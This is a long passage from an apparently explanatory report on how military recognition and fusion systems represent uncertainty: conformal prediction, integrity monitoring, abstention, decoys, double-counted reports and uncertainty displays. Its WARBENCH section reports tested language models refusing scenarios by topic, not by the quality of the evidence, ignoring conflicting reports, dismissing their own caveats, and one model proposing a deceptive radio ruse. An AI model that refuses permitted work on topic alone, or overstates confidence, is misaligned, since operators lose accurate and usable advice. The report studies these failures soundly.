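An unfamiliar combination of vehicle and viewing angle can be harder to catch. Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types seen at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on ten types seen only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network correctly identified 69% of images of the 30 types but only 9% of images of the other ten. It mislabeled 90% of the images of those ten as one of the 30. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22%, so adding them for most types made the network worse at recognizing the rest. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications but reports only the labels, so we don't know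 the confidence scores.

Shaya proposes a fix that needs no new network. The system has the angle at which the radar took the image, so it can look up the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. If the software checks only the vehicle the network picked, it will usually find no gap, because the network tends to pick vehicles it has seen at that angle. If it checks all 40, it will send every image taken at 60 degrees to the analyst. The system would need other information, such as which vehicles the enemy has in the area, to narrow the list.

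### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of possible labels, such as "tank or truck", chosen to contain the right answer at a rate specified in advance. The developer needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of labelled images that the classifier hasn't seen.

Suppose a developer has nine calibration images and wants the set to contain the right type at least 80% of the time. For each image, the developer subtracts the probability the classifier gave to the right type from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly. In order, the nine results are:

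0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.13, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.70, 0.90

The rule is to take the result at position (*n* + 1) × 0.80, rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration images. Here that is the eighth result, 0.70. For a new image, the system lists every type with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%. An image scored 87% tank, 10% truck and 3% car gives "tank", while one scored 50%, 40% and 10% gives "tank or truck".

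This works because the new image's result is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when ranked with the other nine, provided the new image comes from the same source as they do. In eight of those positions, its result is no higher than 0.70, so the list includes the right type. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, although the lists get longer.

The argument fails in fog because a foggy image is more likely than a clear one to land in the highest positions. Even if the calibration set includes foggy images, a change in their proportion is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the lists contain the right type for 90% of clear images and 50% of foggy ones. A calibration set with three clear images to every foggy one gives 80% overall. In a week with three foggy images to every clear one, the figure falls to 60%, but the system still reports 80%. *Conformal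 Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same failure. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee also failed when only the proportions of the different types changed, as they would if the enemy moved its tanks elsewhere.

A weighted version tries to correct for the change by giving more influence to calibration images that resemble current conditions. As *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sets out, each image gets this weight:

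weight = how likely the image is in current conditions ÷ how likely it was in the calibration data

Someone has to estimate the numerator of that fraction during the operation. If the calibration set contains no fog, weighting its examples cannot correct for fog. When conditions drift slowly, developers can give more weight to recent results, but this works only if someone keeps confirming what the objects actually were.

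### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* gave developers a reason to consider a separate threshold for each condition. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (November 2026) tried this with conformal risk control, a version of conformal prediction that limits an average loss, here the share of objects a detector misses. The study left the detector itself, a large YOLO model, unchanged. For each kind of weather, it chose the highest confidence threshold that satisfied:

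*n* / (*n* + 1) × average share missed + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ miss budget

The term 1 / (*n* + 1) accounts for the chance that the detector may miss everything in the next image. With 128 calibration images and a 20% limit on misses, the detector can miss an average share of at most 19.4% in calibration.

On DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, the separate thresholds for each condition kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and its miss rate in fog exceeded the allowed limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

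Controlling misses at night produced many more false alarms. On BDD100K, a collection of dashcam images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No one could check 117 false boxes in every frame of a drone's video, so the operator would stop looking at the boxes even though the system met its limit on misses. The detector also could not find 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold, so a 10% limit would have been impossible to meet.

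The method also needs a person or a system to identify the weather. The study tested estimators that used the camera image, but they couldn't reliably identify fog. Even a low rate of misidentification can break the method's guarantee. Suppose the night threshold misses 19% of objects and the clear-day threshold misses 32% at night. If the software mistakes just 8% of night images for day, the average miss rate reaches 20%, which uses up the safety margin. The opposite mistake would probably cause false alarms instead, because the software would apply a permissive night threshold in good light. Smoke would be worse than either mistake, because it matches none of the calibrated conditions and the software would have to classify it as one of them.

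The study proposes dropping the weather label and estimating the probability that each box is real. The system keeps a box if that probability is at least 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user will accept to avoid one miss. For λ = 10, the threshold is 9.1%. When the study counted false alarms as well as misses, separate thresholds for each weather condition did about as well as a single threshold, with a combined penalty 0.98 to 1.03 times as high. But the new probabilities were also inaccurate in fog. About 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% threshold were real, so the system was underestimating their probability and would have discarded some boxes worth keeping.

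### Integrity monitoring

Satellite navigation receivers have long used a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which needs no training images. A receiver usually gets signals from more satellites than it needs to work out its position. If one signal is wrong, no position fits them all, and the receiver can raise an alarm.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted the check to an aircraft that finds its position from a camera image of the runway. A network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and gives an expected error for each coordinate. The software knows where the corners really are on the ground, so it computes the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the image. From there, it works out where the corners should have appeared and compares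 the two. In simplified form:

mismatch = sum of ((observed coordinate − recomputed coordinate) / expected error)²

Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation make up six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. If the expected errors are right, a mismatch above about 9.2 should occur in only 1% of good images. The system flags the whole set of measurements as unreliable when the mismatch exceeds its chosen limit.

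In one of the study's examples, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers then artificially added the same kind of error to their test images, and the mismatch clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. The test covered only one type of large error, and Valentin and colleagues write that the method still needs validation on real-world images.

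The check also depends on accurate expected errors, because underestimates cause constant false alarms and overestimates let faults through. The network slightly underestimated its errors, and the researchers suggest that a safety-critical version might increase each expected error by about 20%.

Integrity monitoring is easier to apply to a drone's own position than to its recognition system, because the drone can work out its position from satellites, motion sensors and landmarks and compare the results. A recognition system has less to compare. Nobody knows in advance where a tank should be, and a label from one camera can't be checked against another measurement unless the designer adds one, such as a radar return or a view from another direction.

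### Measuring the sensor and predicting failure

Some warning signs are available before the classifier runs. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the wanted signal with that of the noise, usually in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

In the harshest radar test by Zhao and colleagues, the noise had ten times the energy of the echo (a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels). Their network still recognised the jamming more often than the aircraft, so a system may be able to report that it is being jammed even when it can't identify the target. However, it might not detect a type of jamming that was absent from its training. A receiver can also check for a sudden rise in total power, a common sign of jamming.

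Similar measures exist for camera images. *Reliability-Consistent Appearance Modeling for RGB-Infrared Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) uses the exposure of the colour image, the variation in brightness within the target, and the target's contrast with its immediate surroundings. For thermal images, it leaves out exposure, because a dark patch there may simply be cold.

None of these figures is a probability of error, so testers have to measure how accuracy changes with each one or train a second model to predict failures from them. *Introspective Perception* (2016) took the second approach and argued that raw sensor data predicts a vision system's failures better than the classifier's own uncertainty does.

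DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a larger effort along these lines, the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. When announcing it, DARPA (2019) stated that autonomous systems could not give real-time feedback when weather or lighting changed their competence. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, the agency awarded four contracts totalling $20.9 million and planned four years of work, including demonstrations on military platforms.

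BAE Systems, one of the contractors, published a short account of its results in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022). Planer and Sierchio used a simulated self-driving car whose network estimated the distance to obstacles, and generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night. A second model learned which conditions affected the network. It predicted how well the network would perform and which pattern of internal activity, or "strategy", the network would use.

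The second model identified more than 95% of the conditions that mattered. It predicted the right strategy in 90% of trials, and scored 100% when it only had to predict the likely mix of strategies. It scored 80% at predicting performance from a simple summary of the conditions and 99% from the full details, which suggests that a warning short enough for an operator to read may lose some accuracy. Planer and Sierchio define a fourth measure, how often the system meets the operator's requirements, but give no figure for it.

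These are a contractor's own results from a simulation in which nobody was trying to deceive the car. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) warns more generally that a machine's assessment of itself relies largely on its own model of the task, which may be wrong from the start. DARPA's *CAML* page now marks the programme as complete but lists no results, so it's unclear how well any of this worked on military equipment.

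### Abstention and its price

Once a system has a measure of its own uncertainty, it can withhold its answer when the measure passes a limit. Its coverage is the share of cases it still answers. To choose the limit, developers sort test outputs from most to least certain, add them to the answered set one at a time, and record the accuracy at each level of coverage.

The second invented system from earlier marked 600 detections at 99% and 400 at 69%. If it abstains below 90%, its error rate falls from 13% to 1%, but its coverage falls to 60% because it withholds 276 correct detections along with 124 wrong ones. The system that marks everything at 87% gains nothing from abstaining, because any limit keeps all of its detections or none.

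The value of abstention therefore depends on the quality of the uncertainty measure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models that abstained when their confidence was low still made errors under cloud, because many wrong answers had high confidence. Abstention would have been even less helpful in one of Rainey and colleagues' results. On noise-free simulated images, the check for unfamiliar inputs flagged 92% of the images for one network. If that network had abstained on all of them, it would have kept 107 images and got 83% of those right, while 92% of the discarded answers were correct.

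Someone also has to handle the cases on which the system abstains. An analyst may have time to review 400 extra images on a quiet day, but fog or jamming can make the system abstain on that many at once. No analyst is available in the last seconds of a missile's flight, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether abstaining means breaking off the attack or continuing on older data. Abstention also can't flag objects that the detector misses entirely.

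### Consistent false data

In the inflatable tank example, only 29% of the 300 objects marked at 87% were real tanks. We assume here that the decoys look exactly like tanks to the camera.

Temperature scaling still gives 87%, because the raw scores haven't changed. Even if the developer later learned the true rate, temperature scaling couldn't lower the figure to match it, because the highest of three probabilities can't fall below 33%. Several networks trained on pictures of tanks will probably agree, and an evidential model will calculate a high evidence score. The check for unfamiliar inputs may perform worst, because a better decoy lies closer to the training images.

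The sensor is working perfectly, but conformal prediction, using the calibration set from the earlier example, lists "tank" for all 300 objects and is right 29% of the time, not the guaranteed 80%. Weighting doesn't help either. It allows for a change in how often different images appear, but it assumes that a given image is as likely to show a tank as it was before, and the decoys have changed that likelihood.

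Integrity monitoring has the best chance of detecting deception, provided that the enemy has left some measurement that doesn't match the others. An inflatable tank that looks right in a photograph may have the wrong temperature or radar return. But Valentin and colleagues point out that if all the measurement errors are consistent with one another, the false measurements can fit a possible answer perfectly, and the check can't detect the fault. A complete false runway painted by an enemy would pass the test that caught the 184-metre error. The check therefore needs to compare measurements that are hard to fake together. A photograph and a matching radar return are much harder to fake than four runway corners in one photograph.

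An enemy who knows that the system abstains can also jam it to make it abstain. The system then gives no answer where it would once have given a wrong one, and that may be all the enemy wants while its vehicles cross a road. A more cautious limit makes this easier, because less jamming will trigger it. A commander can reduce this risk by treating a sudden run of abstentions in one area as a reason to send another sensor there.

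## What happens to uncertainty when sources are combined and summarised?

Sending another sensor gives the commander a second score, which software or an analyst has to combine with the first. Engineers call this data fusion. The lecture notes *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion* define it as combining information from several sources into a robust and complete description of an environment. Fusion can produce a sound conclusion from several pieces of weak evidence. But each step between the sensor and the recommendation can also remove information about uncertainty, so a commander may read a firm statement that rests on one weak score.

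### Thresholds, tracks and summaries

Suppose a detector reports every object that scores at least 80%. One vehicle scores 81% and another 99%. If the detector passes on only the word "tank", the next program in the chain can't tell the two apart.

A threshold can also discard useful evidence. If a thermal camera and a radar each give a 70% chance that a tank is at a certain spot, and the threshold is higher than that, neither reports anything. Together, their readings give a probability of 84%, provided that their errors are independent and the chance of a tank was 50% before either reading.

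*Upstream Data Fusion* (Newman and Mitzel, 2013) describes a way to avoid this loss by taking data from a point near the sensor, before any threshold is applied. The software makes each sensor sensitive enough to respond to faint signatures, which produces many false candidates. It then compares data from different kinds of sensors to find the real targets among the candidates.

In a hypothetical example, a camera with a strict threshold detects half the tanks in a scene and raises false alarms at 10 of 100,000 locations. With a looser threshold, it detects 90% of the tanks but raises 1,000 false alarms. If a radar with the same detection and false alarm rates as the looser camera must confirm each detection, the pair detects 81% of the tanks with only about 10 false alarms. However, if both sensors respond to the same metal sheds, most of the 1,000 false alarms remain. Sending raw data also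 takes more radio capacity than sending a box and a label, which is a problem when an enemy is jamming the link.

After detection, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into the path of one vehicle. In a simple design, the track takes its label from the first detection and keeps it. New frames improve the estimate of the vehicle's position but add no evidence about its type. After ten minutes, the screen shows a smooth path marked "tank", but the label still depends on a single score of 81% from the first detection.

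The tracker can also attach the label to the wrong vehicle. Suppose a tank and a truck pass each other behind trees three times, with a 10% chance each time that the tracker swaps them. If the labels had a 90% chance of being right at the start, they now have about a 70% chance, although nothing on the screen has changed. A tracker could account for this by storing a probability for each vehicle type and adjusting it after every crossing.

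Written reports also lose uncertainty as they are summarised. An analyst notes a "possible tank, 70%, seen once through haze". The next report mentions "a tank near the bridge", and the evening briefing has "enemy armour at the bridge". Each version reasonably shortens the one before, but a planner who reads only the last one can't recover the 70%. The planner may also combine it with other statements that have lost their percentages. If a recommendation depends on three independent statements that are each 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is only 51%.

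### Two reports from one image

The usual rule for combining reports works with odds:

combined odds = prior odds × strength of report 1 × strength of report 2

The strength of a report that a tank is present is how many times more likely we would be to receive it if the tank were there than if it weren't. If the prior odds are even, a report that raises the probability to 80% has a strength of 4, because 80 to 20 is 4 to 1. Two independent reports of this strength give odds of 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or a probability of 94%. If both derive from the same image, the second adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%.

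| Reports, each supporting 80% | Independent | All from one image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% |

A single detection can turn into several reports without anyone intending to mislead. A drone image produces a detection on a shared map, an analyst writes a report from the map, and an allied headquarters issues a warning based on the report. If such detections are wrong one time in five, so is the warning, but an officer who counts the three as independent sources will expect to be wrong only about once in 65 cases.

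Often the officer can't tell whether one report is a copy of another. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, whether or not a tank is present, and there is an even chance that the second report merely repeats the first. If a tank was as likely as not before the reports arrived, two reports of a tank raise the probability to 86%. The result also depends on the prior odds. If only one object in ten is a real target, a single report from such a source raises the probability to 31%, and two independent reports raise it to 64%.

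### Recording where each report came from

A fusion system can avoid double counting if every report carries a record of the images, radar passes and intercepts behind it. The software then removes whatever two reports have in common:

combined odds = odds from report A × odds from report B / odds from the shared evidence

Suppose the prior odds are even and each piece of evidence multiplies them by 4. Report A rests on an image and a radar pass, and report B rests on the same image and a radio intercept, so each report gives odds of 16 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 256 to 1, which counts the image twice. Dividing by 4 removes the second count and gives the correct odds of 64 to 1.

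The drawback is that every person or system that passes on a report has to preserve the record of its sources. An ally may hide its sources, and an analyst who paraphrases a report may leave out where it came from. Successive reports from one human observer cause a similar problem, since someone who mistakes a truck for a tank at noon will probably make the same mistake five minutes later.

Even a complete record shows only which data the sources share. It can't show that one decoy would fool two separate cameras, or that two neural networks share a weakness from their training, so someone still has to judge which sources tend to fail together.

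### Combining estimates conservatively

Some networks have no central computer to keep the full record. *General Decentralized Data Fusion*, a chapter on a method called covariance intersection, explains that militaries may want such networks because they can cut the time needed to add new sensors and computers to aircraft and ships. But an estimate can travel round the network and return to the drone that produced it, where it looks like independent confirmation.

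Covariance intersection combines estimates without assuming that they are independent. For position errors along one direction, the formula is:

1 / combined error² = *w* / error₁² + (1 − *w*) / error₂²

The software chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that gives the smallest overall error. The formula for independent estimates adds both terms without weights. In this invented example, two drones view a vehicle from different sides.

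| Estimate | East–west error | North–south error |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 m | 50 m |
| Drone B | 50 m | 10 m |
| Combined as if independent | 9.8 m | 9.8 m |
| Combined by covariance intersection | 13.9 m | 13.9 m |

The conservative result doesn't understate the error, however much evidence the drones share, as long as no drone understated its own error. If the drones really were independent, the stated error is 14 metres when 10 would have been justified. Treating shared evidence as independent can be worse. If one estimate with a 20-metre error circulates and the software counts it ten times as independent evidence, the stated error shrinks to about 6 metres while the real error stays at 20.

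A similar rule for labels takes a weighted average of the evidence, so any number of reports at 80% combine to 80%. A unit that requires 90% before it acts would keep waiting for corroboration it already has. This conservative rule isn't always safer for civilians. If three independent sources each support an 80% probability that a vehicle is an ambulance, the correct figure is 98%, but the rule still gives 80%.

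### When sources disagree

*Uncertainty in Ontologies* (2011) observes that when sources disagree and the user has no reason to trust one over another, the combined statement is typically uncertain. Some fusion rules hide that uncertainty. The study favours belief theory (Dempster–Shafer theory), in which a source can assign belief to "tank or truck" without dividing it between the two. The theory's standard rule for combining sources discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest.

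Dempster's rule for combining evidence can make an unlikely answer look certain when sources conflict. If one source gives 99% to "tank" and 1% to "truck", and another gives 99% to "car" and 1% to "truck", the rule gives "truck" 100% because it is the only answer both sources consider possible. Multiplying ordinary probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% gives the same result. The software can warn the user by showing how much of the combined weight it discarded because the sources disagreed, which here is 99.99%.

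*On Uncertainty and Robustness in Large-Scale Intelligent Data Fusion Systems* (Marlin, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2020) addresses uncertainty at the level of the whole system. It develops a framework for reasoning about where uncertainty comes from, how to represent it and how to reduce it. It then considers how to arrange people, algorithms and machine-learning components into a workflow that meets the mission's goals despite the remaining uncertainty. The Army Research Laboratory, DARPA and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency supported the work.

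In C4ISRNET's *Army researchers seek to provide more data to soldiers through two projects* (2021), Army researcher Maggie Wigness gave manipulated data, random noise and a sensor degraded by an attack as examples of those sources. In an earlier Army project, Kaplan, Cho and colleagues wanted uncertainty to be high whenever a new case doesn't resemble the training data (*Uncertainty-aware Artificial Intelligence for More Effective Decision Making*, 2018). They applied this to neural networks and to the higher-level models that reason from the networks' outputs. That matters for fusion because a warning from an image classifier is of little use if the next stage ignores it.

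The Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021), a press account of work by Marlin and colleagues, claims that the research teaches neural networks when to say "I am sure" and be right. But the account gives no accuracy or calibration figures, so it is weak evidence that a working fusion system can do this. It also quotes Abdelzaher as saying that operators knew what a dot on an old radar screen meant, but may not be able to tell why a modern system reached a conclusion or how confident it is.

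### Language models with missing or contradictory intelligence

A language model can read reports, summarise them and rank the options, doing the work of several people in the reporting chain. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, calls such models highly inaccurate where safety depends on precision, and doubts that people who double-check the models' work will catch every mistake. A checker who sees only the summary has an even harder job, because nothing in it shows that a qualification has been left out.

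In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform when intelligence is poor. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, replaced the names of countries and places, and asked each model to draft a plan of action. They scored decision quality from 0 to 1, covering the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of friendly troops.

The nine models came from three groups:

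- commercial models available only through their makers: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- large open models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick
- small models that can run on a laptop: Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B

The study simulated missing intelligence by removing 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, and contradictory intelligence by replacing the same shares of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. With 40% of the facts contradicted, it scored 0.48, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

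Contradiction lowered the best model's scores far more than omission at the same nominal level, although the two levels aren't directly comparable because one counts sentences and the other counts tactical facts. The scores alone don't show poor judgment, because a plan will get worse when the facts it needs are missing, and the study has no human planners for comparison.

From reading the models' answers, Li and colleagues report that models short of information did not consistently become cautious or ask for clarification. When the text about terrain and civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, the models often decided by comparing the numbers alone. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one and ignore the other.

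The design of the test may have encouraged this. The example prompt tells the model to draft a detailed and specific plan, and the scoring rules give no points for asking a question or saying the evidence is too thin. A staff officer given the same instructions might also have produced a plan. The study doesn't report how many answers included a request for more information, so we can't tell how rare caution was or whether better instructions would have increased it.

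Three of the nine language models tested also did the scoring, using checklists from military law experts. A comparison of these three judges with human experts covered 27 scenarios, but the reported accuracy figures are for spotting legal violations, not for assessing tactical quality.

Some models refused to answer, including GPT-5.4 Pro, which refused 18.4% of the scenarios. The refusals seem to have depended on the subject rather than the quality of the evidence. The commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from post-Soviet Eurasia. A user therefore shouldn't read a refusal as cautious abstention.

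A plan can mention a doubt and then dismiss it, as in one published answer from DeepSeek-V3.2. The model had to reopen a supply route during a dust storm that, according to the answer, grounded the model's helicopters. It proposed a fake radio message to make the rebels fear an imminent helicopter attack. The answer includes the caveat that the plan relies on irrational behaviour by the rebels, then calls this "a sound bet". It gives no probability that the trick would work and no alternative if it failed.

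Asking models to write out their reasoning raised decision quality by an average of 0.02 in the five models that supported it. That comparison used the complete scenarios, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps when facts are missing. Li and colleagues call their results a snapshot of early 2026.

### Can a plan be reliable?

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Anthony Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College argues that reliability is the wrong standard for much of this work. A system is reliable in this sense if testers have shown that it gives accurate and repeatable results under the expected conditions. Pfaff accepts that standard for a classifier. An operator can, at least in principle, check whether an object marked as a tank is a tank, and developers can retrain the model if it is wrong.

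A plan offers no such check, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work. Even the result may not show whether the plan was sound, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. He adds that reliability can be dangerous too, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails.

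He would instead judge how well the people, software and data together fit the situation. Commanders would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly, whether its explanations are plausible, and whether it improves with feedback. On this view, uncertainty becomes "a demand signal for adaptation".

The argument works better for plans than for predictions, which Pfaff puts in the same category. A forecast that a brigade will cross a river within two days either comes true or doesn't, so a staff can record many such forecasts and check their calibration. This check fails when the commander acts on a forecast, for example by destroying the bridge, because nobody can then know whether the brigade would have crossed. The staff can also test parts of a plan, such as its fuel calculations and travel times. Commanders assess fit over repeated decisions, so it helps them less with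 the first one.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) also describes how people spend more of their time interpreting results as machines take over sorting and matching reports. It cites a finding that AI let a fire support team in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps do with 20 people what had taken far more during the Iraq War. This shift may make doubt easier to overlook, because the people who once did the sorting might have noticed that two reports came from the same image.

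### Searching for confirming evidence

*Fighting with Data* opens with an imagined case in which software flags an unusual formation of armoured vehicles. Soldiers suspect that the formation is a feint or protects something valuable, and they set the model to search for signals and vehicle movements consistent with either explanation. A search like this can be useful, but it can also find support for a false explanation.

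Suppose the software searches 20 independent reports for signs of a feint. Each report has an 80% chance of supporting a feint if there is one and a 20% chance if there isn't. Even if there is no feint, the software has a 93% chance of finding at least two supporting reports. If it shows the commander two of them and mentions nothing else, the combination rule gives a 94% probability of a feint, assuming even prior odds. But the software was very likely to find at least two supporting reports among the 20 whether or not there was a feint, so finding them raises the probability only from 50% to 52%.

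The software does not show what the other 18 reports contained. If none of them supported a feint, the full set would be overwhelming evidence against it. The software therefore has to show the reports it found, how many it searched, and how many pointed the other way.

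## How should uncertainty be shown to an operator?

An officer looking at 300 symbols on a map can't read the history behind each one. The display's designer has to decide how much of the system's uncertainty to show and how to show it, and every option leaves out some information.

### What each form shows and hides

| Form | Example | What the reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
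| Percentage | Tank, 60% | A figure to compare with other detections | Which claim it covers, and how well tested it is |
| Range | Tank, 57–63% | How much testing supports the figure | Whether tonight resembles the tests |
| Probability word | Likely a tank | A rough level, easy to say over a radio | Differences within the word's range |
| Category | Suspect | How to treat the object for now | How close the call was, and why |
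| Error ellipse | Oval around a symbol | Where to search | Whether the object is a tank at all |
| Faded or blurred symbol | Pale tank symbol | That some doubt exists | How much doubt, and about what |
| No answer | Cannot classify | That a person has to decide | The system's best guess |

A range shows how precisely a detector's accuracy has been measured, which a single percentage can't. A detector that was right in 6 of 10 foggy tests and one that was right in 600 of 1,000 would both appear on a screen as 60%. But the first detector's true accuracy in such fog could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, while the second's range is 57% to 63%. Even a narrow range accounts only for chance in the tests, not for smoke or decoys that the testers never tried.

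Fading symbols to show doubt makes the most doubtful objects the hardest to see, and a pale symbol might still mark a real launcher under a net. Many readers will also take a pale symbol to mean an old report, so a designer who fades symbols for age needs another way to show doubt about identity.

An empty patch of map is also ambiguous. It could mean that a sensor searched the area and found nothing, that the search was inconclusive, or that no working sensor had covered the area. Shading the uncovered areas would at least distinguish the third case from the other two.

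### Military conventions for doubtful information

Armed forces graded doubtful information long before they had image classifiers. DOD's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), the current US standard for map symbols, uses the shape and colour of a symbol's frame to show whose side an object is on, and a red diamond means hostile. A dashed frame marks a weaker judgement, so a suspect object gets a dashed red diamond. "Unknown" means that someone has evaluated the object without identifying it, while "pending" means that nobody has evaluated it yet. An AI system could use the same distinction to separate images it could not classify from images it has not yet processed.

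These categories describe allegiance, which an image classifier usually doesn't measure. Russia and Ukraine have both used the T-72 tank, so a correct "T-72" label doesn't justify a red diamond.

An older version of the standard, *MIL-STD-2525B w/CHANGE 2*, has a field beside the symbol where a letter grades the source's reliability and a number grades the credibility of the particular report. The letter runs from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable. F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability, but a newcomer could easily take it for the worst grade. In the usual scheme for the number, 1 means that other sources have confirmed the report and 6 means that nobody can judge its truth.

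Grading the source with a letter and the report with a number keeps the source's record separate from the report's content, which a single percentage can't do. A permanent letter for the whole system would mislead, because a detector might deserve a B in clear weather and an F in smoke, where nobody has tested it. Agreement between two reports doesn't justify a 1 if both came from the same image.

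US intelligence agencies also tie probability words to fixed ranges in their published analytic standards. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Fixed ranges stop one reader from taking "likely" as 55% and another as 90%, but they hide differences within each range. Detections at 56% and 79% both count as "likely", although the first is wrong about twice as often. Under the same standards, "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. A classifier's "high confidence" usually means a high score, but an analyst trained in the intelligence meaning could take it to mean that the evidence is good.

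US fire-support doctrine sorts target-location error into six categories, from up to 6 metres to more than 305 metres. NATO's symbol standard allows a drawing of position uncertainty instead. *Area of uncertainty*, a page in Luciad's mapping software documentation, describes a circle or ellipse around an object's most likely location, based on its last reported position and the sensor's accuracy.

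The size of that circle depends on what "most likely" means. Suppose errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 metres both east–west and north–south. A circle with a radius of 20 metres around the reported position contains the true position only 39% of the time. A radius of about 24 metres contains it half the time, and a radius of 43 metres contains it 90% of the time. A display should therefore state the percentage next to the circle, especially if the officer is using it to choose a weapon.

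### Experiments with markings and threat displays

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites a ranking by MacEachren and colleagues of six ways to show uncertainty, in which fuzziness was the most intuitive and transparency the least. But people who find a blurred symbol intuitive on a page may still find it unpleasant on a moving target.

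Gardony had already found signs of this in a virtual-reality experiment with US soldiers, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). A simulated soldier in friendly, enemy or blended camouflage walked towards the participant from about 50 or 100 metres away. The participant decided whether to shoot him or let him pass, while watching nearby windows for a civilian. In separate blocks of 24 trials, the approaching soldier had a yellow box around him, a soft yellow glow or no marking. The software also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street.

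The study analysed data from 40 soldiers and found no clear difference in friend-or-foe errors between the three conditions, which isn't surprising, since the markings didn't show which side the man was on. Frustration averaged 45 with the glow, 38 with the box and 36 with no marking, and soldiers who felt more frustrated with the glow also made more errors. Several reported eye discomfort, possibly because the glow seemed to flicker. The glow didn't represent uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show how a blur would work for that purpose, but it does suggest that designers should test a blurred mark on moving targets before using it to signal uncertainty.

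The 2024 experiment showed an uncertain threat estimate above the box, as either a bar that filled from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy" or a row of ten dots that filled the same way. The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the target approached, so participants could judge the uncertainty from how much the display fluctuated. A half-filled bar means that the software can't tell friend from enemy, not that the threat is moderate.

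Gardony and colleagues analysed data from 29 of their 36 soldiers. Targets started at 50 or 75 metres. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, but the results for unblended camouflage patterns differed with distance.

| Starting distance and display | Wrong when the soldier answered "enemy" | Wrong when the soldier answered "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
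| Near, bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" and were usually right when they did. With either display, they lost that caution for far targets. In the study's interpretation, they trusted the software more when a target was hard to see. This loss of caution is also a concern because a wrong "enemy" answer means shooting a friendly soldier. For far targets, the estimated share of wrong "enemy" answers roughly doubled with the displays, and "friendly" answers became no more accurate.

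The evidence for that doubling is weak. The published uncertainty interval for the bar's 39% runs from 1% to 22%, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint. The result for the dots is in the same direction, but its interval overlaps with the one for the box. The displays may also have been least accurate when soldiers used them, because the soldiers answered in only 3.3 seconds on average and the estimate improved as the target walked closer. A steadier display that stayed blank until it had enough evidence might have produced different results.

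### Labels on a map and cues that miss

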